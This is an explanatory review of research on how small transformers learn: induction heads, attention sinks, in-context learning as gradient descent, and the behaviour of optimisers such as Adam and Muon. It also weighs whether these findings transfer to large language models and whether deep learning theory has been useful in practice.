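### Why the induction head appears suddenly

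The model starts by predicting from the frequencies of single states. With enough chains, its loss plateaus at this stage and then drops abruptly as the induction head forms. To explain the drop, Gibson and colleagues reduced the transformer to an attention-only model with eight parameters plus position biases, using the fact that all states play the same role on average. Most of these stayed near zero in training. Two of the others controlled the transition: δ, the first layer's preference for the previous state, and β, the strength of the second layer's matching.

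A rough calculation suggests that neither parameter helps until the other has grown, and that both could just as well become negative. A more careful one finds a small push on each in the right direction. For sequences of length N, near the plateau,

dβ/dt ≈ I·H/(3N)

dδ/dt ≈ F/(3N)

where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N, which grows like log N, and I and F are positive constants that depend on the chains. F is about 0.08 here. It is positive because a chain is slightly more likely than chance to return to the state it was in two steps before. Both parameters creep upwards until the softmax makes attention sharp, and then the loss falls quickly.

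The researchers tested this by resampling the second-to-last state in each sequence, which removes the push on δ. As predicted, δ then grew with the square of time instead of in proportion to it. The theory also predicts that when the model predicts only the last state, the plateau lasts for a time proportional to N/log N, where N is the number of states. Going from 256 to 512 states would therefore make it about 1.8 times as long. A two-layer transformer without its first MLP followed this rule under stochastic gradient descent. More sophisticated optimisers and position encodings caused effects that the theory doesn't capture.

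### How many chains it takes

The induction head takes about the same time to form regardless of the number of chains, but memorising takes longer with more chains. In the main experiments, memorising came first with fewer than about 94 chains, and the induction head came first with more. Near this threshold, models that differed only in their random starting weights split into those that formed an induction head early and those that had not formed one after 50,000 training steps.

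Gibson and colleagues explain the sharp split by treating the model's prediction as a weighted mixture of two circuits. Training gives more weight to whichever circuit currently predicts better. The other circuit then has less influence on the output, so its gradient shrinks and it learns more slowly. The circuit that predicts better early in training can therefore keep most of the weight, even if the slower one would eventually have predicted better.

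Two interventions support this account. Slowing only the learning of previous-state attention roughly doubled the threshold without changing what the model could compute. Giving the second MLP the identity of each sequence's chain sped up memorisation and raised the threshold about tenfold.

Earlier studies had proposed parts of this explanation. *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* found that the memorising and generalising circuits of a small transformer are largely independent. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, analysed a model with a gate that selects between stored answers and the context, and used it to explain why in-context learning can appear and later fade.

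The same thing happens above 94 chains, where the model first generalises, but with more training memorises the chains and gets worse on new ones. The switch to memorising takes longer as the number of chains approaches a second threshold, estimated at about 7,000, beyond which the model should never switch. The delay grows roughly as one over the squared distance to the threshold, so it would be about four times as long for 5,500 chains as for 4,000. The threshold is extrapolated, because a model that hasn't memorised yet might still do so later. Estimating it from the share of chains that models memorise gives about 5,000 instead.

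The first threshold depends on which circuit learns faster, and the second probably depends on how many tables the model can store and retrieve. In a simplified version of the memorising circuit, removing one hidden layer from the second MLP cut the threshold by a factor of ten, while adding a layer to the first MLP barely changed it. Widening the task vector raised it.

The memorising circuit can also learn to generalise. A table for ten states has 100 entries. When the simplified circuit had a task vector of about that length and was trained on enough chains, it predicted new chains almost as well as the best generalising strategy, even though it had no induction head. Good performance on new tasks is therefore not enough to show that a model uses an induction head.

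## Do the findings hold in full-scale language models?

A study of a small transformer can support three kinds of claim about a mechanism:

- The mechanism can arise: training produces it in at least one model.
- A behaviour requires it: no model of a certain kind can do the task without it.
- Large language models use it: the mechanism produces the behaviour in models such as Llama or GPT-3.

Induction heads, which copy what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, can arise in two-layer models without MLPs. Showing what a task requires, however, takes a proof that covers every model of a certain kind, such as the proof that a one-layer transformer must be very large to do the general induction task.

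Neither kind of result establishes what a large model does. A large model has many more heads and layers, so it may have several ways to do a task that a small model can do in only one. Researchers need to measure the large model itself to find out which one it uses, and preferably also run experiments that change the model.

### Induction heads and in-context learning

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that induction heads are responsible for most in-context learning in transformers of every size. They measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. They studied 34 language models, from attention-only models with one layer to full-scale models with up to 13 billion weights.

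In models with more than one layer, this difference jumped from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 early in training, while induction heads were forming. One-layer models had no induction heads and no jump.

Because two things can happen together without one causing the other, the researchers also changed the architecture. They let each head mix a token's key with the key of the token before it:

new kⱼ = c kⱼ + (1 − c) kⱼ₋₁

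where c is a trainable number between 0 and 1. A single layer can then form an induction head without help from an earlier one. With this change, the jump appeared in one-layer models too, and it came earlier in deeper ones.

The strongest evidence came from ablation, which means disabling part of a trained model and measuring the effect. Disabling the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning in small attention-only models. It also reduced in-context learning in small models with MLPs, but that result is harder to interpret because some in-context learning could come from attention and MLPs working together.

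Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their full-scale models, so they relied on the timing of the jump, which they measured from only about 15 saved versions of each model, and on examples of what individual heads do. One head in a 40-layer model copied random sequences as an induction head does, but it also helped to translate between English, French and German by attending to the next word to translate in an earlier version of the sentence. Another head could match patterns. In a list where a month and an animal were labeled 0 and a month and a fruit were labeled 1, it put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right category.

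The researchers rated their own evidence as follows.

| Claim | Small attention-only models | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

They also noted that the jump could instead be the point at which a model learns to combine layers in general, so that induction heads and other mechanisms form together. Large models have room for more of these other mechanisms, which could account for most of the jump.

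Later research identified such a mechanism in function-vector heads, which produce a vector representing the task shown in the prompt, such as giving a word's opposite. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared these heads with induction heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. To find function-vector heads, they recorded each head's average output on prompts with ten examples of a task. They then inserted that average while the model processed prompts whose example answers had been shuffled. If the correct answer became more likely, the head carried information about the task.

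The top 2% of induction heads and the top 2% of function-vector heads did not overlap in seven of the models, and overlapped by 5–15% in the rest. But the function-vector heads typically had higher induction scores than 90% of all heads, so an experiment that removes many induction heads is likely to also remove some function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt therefore removed induction heads while keeping the top function-vector heads, and separately removed function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads. They measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten examples in each prompt.

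In models with more than a billion weights, removing the induction heads lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing the function-vector heads still lowered it substantially. In the smallest model, with 70 million weights, removing either type had similar effects. A researcher who studied only small models would therefore overestimate how much large models depend on induction heads for these tasks.

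The two studies measured different things, so the later one doesn't refute everything in the earlier one. Induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads for the loss difference that Olsson and colleagues used in models with more than 345 million weights, although the gap was smaller in larger models. Much of that measure probably reflects repeated names and phrases. In the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter book, most of the predictions that changed during the jump involved repeated tokens, such as the later parts of "Dursleys".

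Induction heads may still be important for learning the tasks that function-vector heads perform. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had started as induction heads, but no head changed the other way. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that learning induction helps a model develop the more complex function-vector mechanism. If they are right, findings from a small model could hold for an early stage of a large model's training but not for the finished model.

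Attention only partly explains even simple copying. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) tested eight small open models by removing the strongest induction head and, separately, the MLP in the same layer. In Pythia-70M, the score for completing copied sequences fell by 1.41 without the head and by 2.16 without the MLP. The comparison is uneven because an MLP has far more weights than one head, but the larger effect came from removing a component that attention-only models lack.

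### In-context learning as gradient descent

Small models trained on regression prompts can learn to perform a step of gradient descent on the examples. In *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022), von Oswald and colleagues hypothesized that, more generally, transformers trained to predict the next item in a sequence learn from the context in this way. Dai and colleagues then argued that GPT-style language models in effect fine-tune themselves on the examples in a prompt.

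In the regression models, gradient descent adjusts a small model that exists only in the computation, such as the w in ŷ = wz, whereas fine-tuning would adjust the weights of the language model itself.

In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) object that the existence of weights that implement gradient descent doesn't show that language models have them. The regression models train only on prompts made of examples of the task, whereas language models train on ordinary text and learn to use examples from that training.

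Researchers tested LLaMA-7B on four text classification datasets, either putting up to eight examples in its prompt or fine-tuning it on the same examples. They then compared the ten tokens that each version ranked most likely. The prompted and fine-tuned versions agreed less with each other than the prompted version did with itself when the examples were reordered. Fine-tuning only the value matrix of one layer, where the small internal model might be according to the theory, did not eliminate this difference.

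Another test is to change the order of the examples. Ordinary gradient descent averages the gradient over all the examples, so their order has no effect. But the order of examples in the prompt did affect LLaMA-7B's output, and more than example order affected the results of stochastic gradient descent or Adam, which can process examples one after another.

Shen and colleagues also point out that, in a model as wide as LLaMA, von Oswald's construction would set more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices to zero. LLaMA's actual matrices have far fewer entries near zero. This argument is weaker, because a linear attention layer can compute the same thing in rotated coordinates, where those entries are no longer zero.

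The researchers could not test every set of weights that might contain an internal model, and they acknowledge that equivalence for all models and tasks may be too strong a hypothesis to test. Their results are strong evidence against the idea that language models fine-tune themselves, but a language model could still do something like gradient descent on a small internal model for some tasks.

*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) re-examined the evidence of Dai and colleagues. It used cosine similarity to measure whether examples in the prompt change the output of each attention layer in the same direction as fine-tuning does. The similarity was between 0.04 and 0.17 on five datasets for a language model with 1.3 billion weights, and between 0.04 and 0.18 for an untrained model, which cannot learn from examples.

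The results were less one-sided on a second measure, based on changes in the match scores. The trained model scored higher on three of the five datasets, by a large margin on one of them (0.31 compared with 0.05).

Deutch and colleagues also point out that when a model reads a prompt, each layer receives information only from earlier layers. In gradient descent, the update to a layer also depends on later layers, because the gradient passes back through them. A version of gradient descent that updates each layer without using later ones raised the average similarity from 0.10 to 0.17, which is still low.

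A more recent paper approaches the question differently. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, prove that adding examples to a prompt has exactly the same effect as changing the weights of the MLP. Let a be the output of attention without the examples, a + δ the output with them, and W the first matrix of the MLP. Leaving aside the residual stream, the effect of the examples is the same as adding

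ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

to W and removing the examples, because ΔW multiplied by a is Wδ. If W were the number 2, a were 1 and δ were 0.5, the MLP would compute 2 × 1.5 = 3. Raising W to 3 would give the same result without the examples.

This is true for any prompt and any weights, even an untrained model's, so it can't show that a model has learned to do gradient descent. Dherin and colleagues also write the weight changes as a series of gradient steps, but they acknowledge that any series of weight changes can be written this way. The steps match ordinary least-squares regression only for linear attention with specially chosen weights.

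*Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?* (2025) starts from the opposite assumption, that a gradient update does not already have the same effect as a prompt, and tries to train models so that it does.

### Attention sinks

In many large language models, most heads put much of their attention on the first token of the text, even when that token carries no useful information. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. They used a one-layer model to develop an explanation for attention sinks, then tested it on large models.

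*Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai and colleagues, 2024) introduces a task called Bigram-Backcopy. Each sequence begins with a special start token, and most of the characters after it depend only on the character before them, with probabilities taken from Shakespeare. The exceptions are characters that follow a trigger ("t", "e" or a space). These copy the character before the trigger, so "at" is followed by "a".

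In a one-layer transformer with one head and an MLP, the MLP learned the usual character pairs, and the head learned to copy after triggers. After other characters, anything the head copied from the text would disturb the MLP's prediction. But softmax weights have to add up to one, so the head can't give every token zero weight. It attended to the start token, whose value vector had become very small, so it added almost nothing to the output. Guo and colleagues call the head active after triggers and dormant otherwise.

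To explain how this develops, they fixed the MLP at the correct probabilities and trained only the match score α and the value vector of the start token. Suppose that M other tokens have scores of zero. The start token then gets a share e^α/(e^α + M) of the attention, and once α is large, the rest is about Me^(−α). Near the best prediction, the extra loss is proportional to the square of a small disturbance, so the gradient shrinks like e^(−2α):

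dα/dt ≈ c e^(−2α)

which gives α ≈ ½ ln t plus a constant. With ten other tokens, 90% of the attention requires a score of 4.5 and 99% requires 6.9. Getting from the lower score to the higher one takes about 120 times as much training.

When the start token gets nearly all the attention, its value vector also approaches one that adds the same small number to the score of every possible next character, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. A small value vector makes it useful to attend to the start token, and that attention in turn keeps the value vector small.

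The theorem derives each change while holding the other fixed. When both change together, the equations also allow the model to settle without a strong sink. The evidence that training produces a strong sink comes from experiments.

Guo and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in large models. In Llama 2-7B, they found a head that was active on computer code and dormant on Wikipedia text. Disabling it made predictions much worse for code but hardly changed them for Wikipedia. They also examined versions of OLMo-7B, an open language model, saved during training. In one layer, attention to the sink tokens rose quickly to above 90% while their value vectors shrank, and in the finished model nearly all other tokens had the same match score with the sinks. The theory had predicted all of this. The researchers found the evidence that the score grew logarithmically in OLMo inconclusive, and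 their analysis of its training used a single test prompt, "Summer is warm. Winter is cold."

Two other findings fit the account. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025), Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues describe a head in Google's Gemma 7B that becomes active when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the start token. They call it a real-world example of the Bigram-Backcopy task. The theory also implies that sinks depend on the softmax, and Guo and colleagues confirmed that replacing the softmax in their one-layer model prevents sinks. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found the same in models with up to a billion parameters, using a function that doesn't force the attention weights to add up to one.

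However, a one-layer model cannot show everything that sinks do in a deep model. Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks keep information from different tokens from mixing too much across many layers. In Gemma 7B, changing a single word, such as "greatest" to "best", affected other tokens much more when they removed the start token. Their theory predicts stronger sinks in larger models, and in Llama 3.1 405B about 80% of heads had a strong sink. This explanation is compatible with the dormant-head one, since a dormant head also mixes less information, but only Barbero and colleagues' explanation gives a reason for sinks to increase with depth.

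Giving heads another place to put their attention doesn't always remove the sink either. Some recent models have a trainable sink parameter for this purpose, but *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) reports that in one of them, DeepSeek-V4, the first token can still receive substantial attention.

### Many solutions to one task

Even in a small model, attention patterns can be a poor guide to how the model works. Wen, Li and colleagues (2023) show this with sequences of brackets in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*. The brackets come in several types, can be nested only to a limited depth, and have to match, so "[()]" is allowed and "([)]" is not. To predict which closing bracket can come next, a model has to identify the last unmatched open bracket. The obvious solution is a head that attends to that bracket, and earlier researchers had seen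 such heads.

Wen and colleagues prove that many other attention patterns work equally well. They consider two-layer models in which the first layer gives each bracket a vector e that depends only on its type and depth. The main requirement is that

(e_open − e_close)ᵀ KᵀQ (x − x′) = 0

for every matching pair of brackets and any two closing brackets x and x′ as the current token. In other words, the difference between the match scores of an open bracket and its partner has to be the same whatever the current token is. The ratio of their attention weights is then constant, so their value vectors can cancel each other.

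Attention that is the same for every token meets this condition. For example, each open bracket can add a vector for its type and depth, and its partner can subtract the same vector. After "[()", the vectors for the two round brackets cancel and only the vector for "[" is left, so the MLP can predict that the next closing bracket must be "]". The attention weights contain no information about which brackets match. Wen and colleagues show that the attention pattern in a layer can be nearly random without affecting the predictions.

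Ordinary training also produced varied attention patterns. Two-layer models with at least 97% accuracy usually did not attend to the last unmatched bracket in the expected way. Models that came closer to meeting the balance condition tended to do better on new data, and training models to meet it more closely helped them with longer sequences. The balance condition was therefore a better guide to performance than whether an attention pattern looked meaningful to a person.

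Researchers may still be able to find out how a particular model works. Wen and colleagues say their results do not contradict research that traces whole circuits rather than single parts. But a circuit in one trained model may be only one of many solutions, so researchers need to repeat the training with different starting weights and architectures before they can expect to find the same circuit elsewhere. The same caution applies to proofs that assume a pattern observed in training, such as the one for the simplified model of attention sinks.

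Large models also solve the same task in different ways. Olsson and colleagues report evidence that GPT-2 has a second kind of induction head. The first head in this circuit copies the position of an earlier occurrence of the current token, rather than information about the previous token. The second head then attends to the position after the copied one. Both kinds pass the usual test of repeating random sequences, so researchers can't tell from that test alone which circuit a model contains.

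### Tests that would strengthen the case

Researchers can test whether a finding holds in full-scale models by changing or restoring one part of the architecture at a time, as Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) did for attention sinks in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*. In large models, the first token's residual stream often contains a few extremely large values. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) found that in Llama-2-7B, the sink begins in the same layer where the first token's vector suddenly becomes much longer, and identified this growth as the trigger.

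Sun and colleagues explain the connection through normalisation. In Llama and Qwen models, one or two early blocks add the large numbers and a few late ones cancel them. In the blocks between, normalisation divides the vector by its length, which makes it almost the same for every text. For example, (1000, 3) and (1000, −2) both become approximately (1, 0), apart from a common scale. Heads can use this nearly constant vector as a fixed target for their attention.

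But when Sun and colleagues changed the normalisation, they could suppress the large numbers and keep the sinks. They could also suppress either one without making the language model worse. A model can therefore create sinks through the large numbers, but it doesn't need them. Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks depend mainly on the width of the attention heads and the lengths of the training texts. Guo and colleagues' simplified model could not have revealed these findings, because it has no normalisation or head width and assumes that the earlier tokens are the same at every position.

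Researchers can also test a finding by predicting a number before measuring it. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that the time until an induction head forms in a simplified two-layer transformer grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the context would roughly quadruple that time.

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, measured the same thing on natural text. If each update uses B texts of C tokens, induction heads appear after about

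574,000 / (B^0.37 C^0.62)

updates. With 16 texts of 1,024 tokens, that is about 2,800 updates. With texts twice as long, it is about 1,820, so longer contexts make induction heads appear after fewer updates instead of more. They do require more text in total, about 60 million tokens compared with 46 million.

The difference probably comes from the data. A longer natural text contains more repeated pairs of tokens and gives the model more predictions to learn from in each update. In a simple lookup task, a longer context may mainly add irrelevant tokens. The small model's account of how an induction head forms could still hold in language models, but its formula for the timing doesn't.

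Across models with 50 million to 7 billion weights, the formula of Aoyama and colleagues predicts numbers of tokens that have a correlation of 0.986 with the observed numbers. Model size made no significant difference, which is encouraging for anyone who studies small models. But the formula's exponents were fitted to training runs, and no theory yet explains their values.

Saved versions of open models let researchers check whether the stages seen in a small model also occur in a large one, provided the first version was saved before the stage in question. Aoyama and colleagues considered Pythia the only available family suitable for studying how induction heads emerge. The earliest saved version of OLMo had already trained on about four billion tokens, and induction heads had probably formed by then. Later versions are still useful for studying slower changes, such as the shrinking of attention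 sinks' value vectors.

Intervening during training gives stronger evidence than observing these versions or disabling heads afterwards. Yin and Steinhardt suggest preventing induction heads from forming and checking whether function-vector heads still develop. Reducing repetition in the training text could prevent them from forming. Aoyama and colleagues' models formed no induction heads when the training texts were 16 tokens or shorter, or when only 30% of the longer texts contained repeated pairs. But removing repetition also changes what else a model can learn, so the experiment would need a comparison in which researchers suppress the heads directly and leave the text unchanged.

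## Has this theory been useful in practice?

A finding can hold in large models without helping anyone build or train one. Two tests help separate useful theory from explanation after the fact: whether the theory predicted a result before researchers measured it, and whether anyone changed their practice because of it. At least one result in deep learning theory passes both tests, but it did not come from stripped-down transformers. The most concrete practical use of these small models so far is as low-compute test beds for optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into weight changes.

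### The critics' case

Simon and colleagues claim that a scientific theory of deep learning is emerging. LawrenceC (2026) is sceptical in *Quick Paper Review*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. LawrenceC thinks they make a better case that there will be some theory than that it will be broad or useful. In LawrenceC's view, the field has mostly explained facts that experimenters already knew, and these explanations have led mainly to more theory. LawrenceC also reports that engineers who train language models say this kind of academic theory hasn't helped them, though this is based on informal conversations.

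LawrenceC allows one notable exception, hyperparameter scaling. Hyperparameters are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate (the optimiser's step size). Trying many values takes little compute for a small model but a great deal for a large one. With the usual setup, the best learning rate falls as a model gets wider, so a value that suits a small model is too high for a large one. A method called μP (maximal update parameterisation) adjusts the learning rates and starting weights for width. In transformers trained on WikiText-2, the best value then stays nearly constant across widths, so developers can tune a narrow model and reuse the settings in a wide one.

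Theorists derived μP by studying infinitely wide networks, and experiments then showed that the settings transfer. μP therefore passes both tests, although Simon and colleagues concede that the theory doesn't fully explain why μP works so well at realistic widths.

LawrenceC objects that researchers could have found the same rules by experiment or from a toy model. For example, a rough calculation gives the μP rule for hidden layers trained with Adam. Suppose a neuron adds up n inputs of size 1, and one training step moves each weight by about η in the direction that raises the neuron's output. The output then rises by about ηn. If the width n grows from 256 to 1,024, η has to fall to a quarter of its value to keep that rise the same.

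The objection is stronger against elaborate mathematics than against small models, since here the answer comes from the small model. LawrenceC also praises toy models of superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. These led to sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to split a model's internal vectors into simpler parts. At least one leading AI company uses variants of them in production.

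LawrenceC's other complaint is that the theory Simon and colleagues describe is limited in scope. It deals with aggregate quantities such as the loss and isn't meant to identify which algorithm a particular network has learned, so it can't be used to audit a model. This describes their programme fairly, but it fits some of the work on small transformers less well. Gibson and colleagues, for example, traced the circuits their model used and explained why one formed before the other.

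*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) argues that there is little evidence that grokking and several other much-studied phenomena occur in real applications, so explaining them one by one may be an inefficient way to make progress. An explanation of grokking could be correct, and even predict the results of new experiments, without helping anyone train a language model.

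LawrenceC soon took back part of the criticism. According to PulseAugur's summary of the follow-up post, *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, LawrenceC now found the research on infinitely wide and deep networks more compelling, particularly a branch called mean field theory, in which networks do learn features. LawrenceC credits this research with predictions that held up in practice, but still considers a full theory of deep learning far from established.

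### Is the missing theory about data?

A commenter on *Quick Paper Review* instead takes theory's failure to connect with the best language models as evidence that researchers are looking in the wrong place, because the commenter considers current theory fairly impressive. If a good theory of learning can't explain these models, much of what needs explaining may lie in the data. For example, writing Ruby code is obviously more like writing Python code than like designing a jet turbine, but it isn't clear how anyone could work this out from the loss functions for the three tasks alone.

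LawrenceC gave three answers:

- Theory was already sophisticated and unhelpful in 2016, so its failure to connect ten years later tells us little that is new. An experiment from that year had shown that neural networks can fit random labels, which never generalise. Any theory of generalisation therefore already had to consider what the network was learning.
- The useful insights didn't need sophisticated mathematics, as superposition and the simple derivation of μP show.
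- The failure of one kind of theory is no reason to expect another kind to succeed. There may be no adequate explanation to find, whether in the data or in the learning process.

LawrenceC adds that generalisation depends on the learner as well as the data, since a rock learns nothing from any dataset.

Results on small transformers support both sides. With longer contexts, induction heads appear later in a simple lookup task but after fewer updates on natural text. This difference suggests that theorists need a better account of data. But merging the key and query matrices can reduce several loss plateaus to one on the same data, so a theory of data alone would not be enough. Simon and colleagues also say that researchers need both, and they list a theory of natural data as an open problem.

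Another LessWrong user, whose own research fits the programme, was more enthusiastic about it but had not yet found a satisfying theory of data. This user saw the progress on hyperparameters as a sign that theorists have begun to describe training in the right terms, a benefit that neither test would detect.

### What the theory's defenders reply

One objection Simon and colleagues anticipate is that decades of effort have produced no theory. They reply that deep learning's practical success is recent, that theorists now have far more to measure, and that the major sciences also took decades to develop. These are reasons for patience, but they don't show that the effort will succeed.

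Some critics say that theorists understand only objects far more primitive than a language model. Simon and colleagues agree that building up to language models will take a long time, but argue that "local theories" of single parts of deep learning are already useful. They give four examples, and these do unevenly on the two tests:

| Example | Did theory predict it? | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling laws, which relate loss to model size, data and computation | No, researchers measured them, and no theory reliably predicts their exponents | Deciding how to divide a computing budget |
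| Hyperparameter scaling | Yes | Tuning large models through small ones |
| Data attribution using the theory of very wide networks | The theory supplied the method | Estimating which training examples influenced an output |
| Optimisers such as Muon | Theory motivated their design, but why they work so well is still an open question | Faster training |

None of the four depends on a stripped-down transformer.

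Simon and colleagues also reply to the objection that AI will understand itself before people understand it. They say that theory is already useful, that breakthroughs will more likely come from experts working with AI than from AI alone, and that people overseeing AI systems will need a theory they can follow. LawrenceC finds this their weakest reply, mainly because of doubts that theory is already useful. The claim about breakthroughs is a forecast, so it doesn't show whether the theory has helped anyone so far.

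### Small models as test beds for optimisers

Most proofs about how transformers learn assume gradient descent or gradient flow, but practitioners train language models with Adam or, increasingly, Muon. Simon and colleagues say it is still "fundamentally unclear" why these consistently do better than stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which is plain gradient descent on small batches. Researchers can study this question in small transformers, which take little compute to train.

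One suspect is uneven curvature. Take a model with two weights, a and b, and the loss

L = ½(100a² + b²)

The loss has 100 times as much curvature along a as along b. Gradient descent with step size η multiplies a by (1 − 100η) at each step, so a grows without limit if η is above 0.02. With a safe step size of 0.01, a reaches zero in one step, but b shrinks by only 1% per step and takes 69 steps to halve. A method that adapts the step size for each weight could use a larger one for b.

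Ahn and colleagues tested whether a small model shows this and other known features of transformer training. Their basic model has three layers of linear attention and no MLPs, and learns regression from 20 examples in the prompt, with inputs of five numbers each. It reproduced all five features that they looked for:

- Adam lowers the loss faster than SGD.
- The error in gradients estimated from small batches is heavy-tailed, which means that very large errors are more common than in a normal distribution.
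- The curvature is more uneven at the points SGD visits than at those Adam visits.
- The loss curves less along the steps that Adam takes than along those that SGD takes.
- The curvature tends to be greater where the gradient is larger.

For the third feature, Ahn and colleagues divided the largest curvature by the median curvature. The table shows how many times larger this ratio was with SGD than with Adam. The figures for the full transformer come from earlier research by others.

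| Model | After 750 steps | After 1,250 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Full transformer, layer 15 | 1.65 | 2.01 |
| Full transformer, layer 17 | 1.91 | 1.43 |
| Full transformer, layer 22 | 3.54 | 2.28 |
| Linear model, 20 examples | 1.76 | 1.58 |
| Linear model, 5 examples | 3.14 | 5.98 |
| Linear model, 20 examples with heavy-tailed inputs | 9.57 | 6.53 |

All the figures are above 1, so the small model matches the direction of the effect, though the results with heavy-tailed inputs varied widely between measurements. A small model also lets researchers change one thing at a time. Heavier-tailed inputs and extra layers each made the distinctive features more pronounced.

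However, researchers had already reported all five features in larger networks, so the small model reproduced known results instead of predicting new ones. Reproducing a feature also doesn't show that it causes Adam's advantage. Ahn and colleagues cite an experiment in which Adam still beat gradient descent when each step used the whole dataset, which removes the batch noise.

They left the design of better optimisers to future work. For a test bed to help with that, new optimisers would have to rank in the same order on it as they do on a language model. They compared only Adam and SGD, and researchers already knew which of those was better.

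### Sign gradient descent as a stand-in for Adam

Adam is hard to analyse because it keeps running averages of past gradients and their squares. Without this memory, it reduces to sign gradient descent, which moves every weight by the same amount and uses the gradient only to choose the direction:

θ ← θ − η sign(∇L)

If two weights have gradients of 100 and 1 and the step size is 0.01, gradient descent moves them by 1 and 0.01, while sign gradient descent moves both by 0.01.

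Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Optimization and Generalization of Two-Layer Transformers with Sign Gradient Descent*, analyse this rule in a model with one softmax attention head and a fixed output layer. They keep the key and query matrices separate. Each input consists of two vectors, a signal that reveals which of two classes the input belongs to and a noise vector that says nothing about the class. Li and colleagues follow training through four stages:

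1. The value weights start to fit the noise in the training examples, within about two steps in their simulation.
2. Each key–query pair comes to respond to an example's noise with matching signs, by about step 10.
3. The combined noise of all the examples determines how the keys and queries respond to the signal, by about step 40.
4. The attention that noise vectors give to the signal falls exponentially, and the remaining signs line up.

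The training loss then falls exponentially, but the loss on new data stays high because the model has memorised the noise. The update rule helps explain this memorisation. Suppose there are 1,000 training examples, each with noise in 100 entries that no other example uses. All the examples push the signal's weight in the same direction, but only one pushes each noise weight. If the signal and noise entries are all about the same size, gradient descent moves the signal's weight about 1,000 times as far as a noise weight. Sign gradient descent moves them equally far, so a training example's 100 noise entries together affect its prediction about 100 times as much as the signal does.

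The theorem assumes much stronger noise than this and doesn't cover gradient descent, so the evidence that gradient descent does better comes from experiments. On noisy images of handwritten digits, gradient descent generalised better than sign gradient descent at every noise level Li and colleagues tested. Adam was also more sensitive to noise than gradient descent.

In simulations, Adam went through similar stages, which supports using the simpler rule to study it. But with Adam's usual long memory of past gradients, part of the final sign alignment didn't appear. Li and colleagues suspect that Adam's momentum, its running average of past gradients, prevented it.

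Li and colleagues recommend improving data quality when training with Adam. The advice follows from the theory, but they report no case of anyone acting on it, and cleaner data would probably help with any optimiser. Their two-vector inputs are also modelled on images, and they leave language data to future research.

### Why Muon learns all heads at once

Muon treats the gradient of a weight matrix as a whole, through its singular value decomposition:

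G = U S Vᵀ

The diagonal of S holds the strengths of the separate patterns in the gradient. Muon's update is approximately UVᵀ, which gives every pattern a strength of 1. If a gradient contains patterns of strength 4 and 0.01, gradient descent changes the weights 400 times as much along the first as along the second, while Muon changes them about equally along both. This is roughly similar to sign gradient descent, which changes each single weight by the same amount.

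Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, study how this affects the order of learning. Their theory uses a simplified Muon without momentum. In a two-layer linear network, both layers' strengths for a pattern grow from near zero at the same constant rate. After time t, each strength is about t and their product is about t², so the network finishes learning a pattern of strength s at about t = √s. A pattern of strength 4 therefore takes about 2 units of time and a pattern of strength 1 takes about 1, so the weaker pattern is finished first, whereas gradient descent learns the stronger one first.

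The same reasoning applies to linear attention with one key vector and one query vector per head, where gradient descent from small weights learns one head at a time. With very long prompts, a head has learned a direction of variance λ when the product of its value, key and query strengths reaches 1/λ. Under simplified Muon, all three strengths grow together, so their product at time t is t³, which reaches 1/λ at t = λ^(−1/3). Directions with variances of 0.4 and 0.1 therefore take 1.36 and 2.15 units of time. The second head takes 1.6 times as long as the first, compared with about 16 times under gradient descent, and the loss has no plateau between the two.

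The proof assumes as many heads as directions and starting weights aligned with those directions. Even so, it shows how much a theory can depend on the optimiser, because the stages that Zhang and colleagues derived for this model disappear when only the update rule changes.

Dragutinović and colleagues suspected that learning all the heads at once could have a downside, because related skills might end up in separate heads instead of sharing one. To test this, they trained two-layer softmax transformers to count around a circle of eight numbers. With a skip of 3, for example, the sequence runs 1, 4, 7, 2, 5 and so on. The training sequences used skips of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. The model trained with SGD handled the unseen skip of −2 nearly as well as 2, but the model trained with Muon did badly on −2. The SGD model relied more on one head than the Muon model, which used both more equally.

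In another experiment, they trained an image classifier on handwritten digits with an added pixel whose position gave away the answer, then tested it on digits without the pixel. SGD reached a higher peak accuracy than Muon when the pixel was faint, but a lower one when it was bright. This fits the theory, because SGD learns the stronger feature first, which helps only if that feature is the digit itself.

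This work does better on the first test than the other optimiser studies because the theory suggested where Muon would fail before the researchers ran the experiments. The theory predicted the direction of the difference but not its size.

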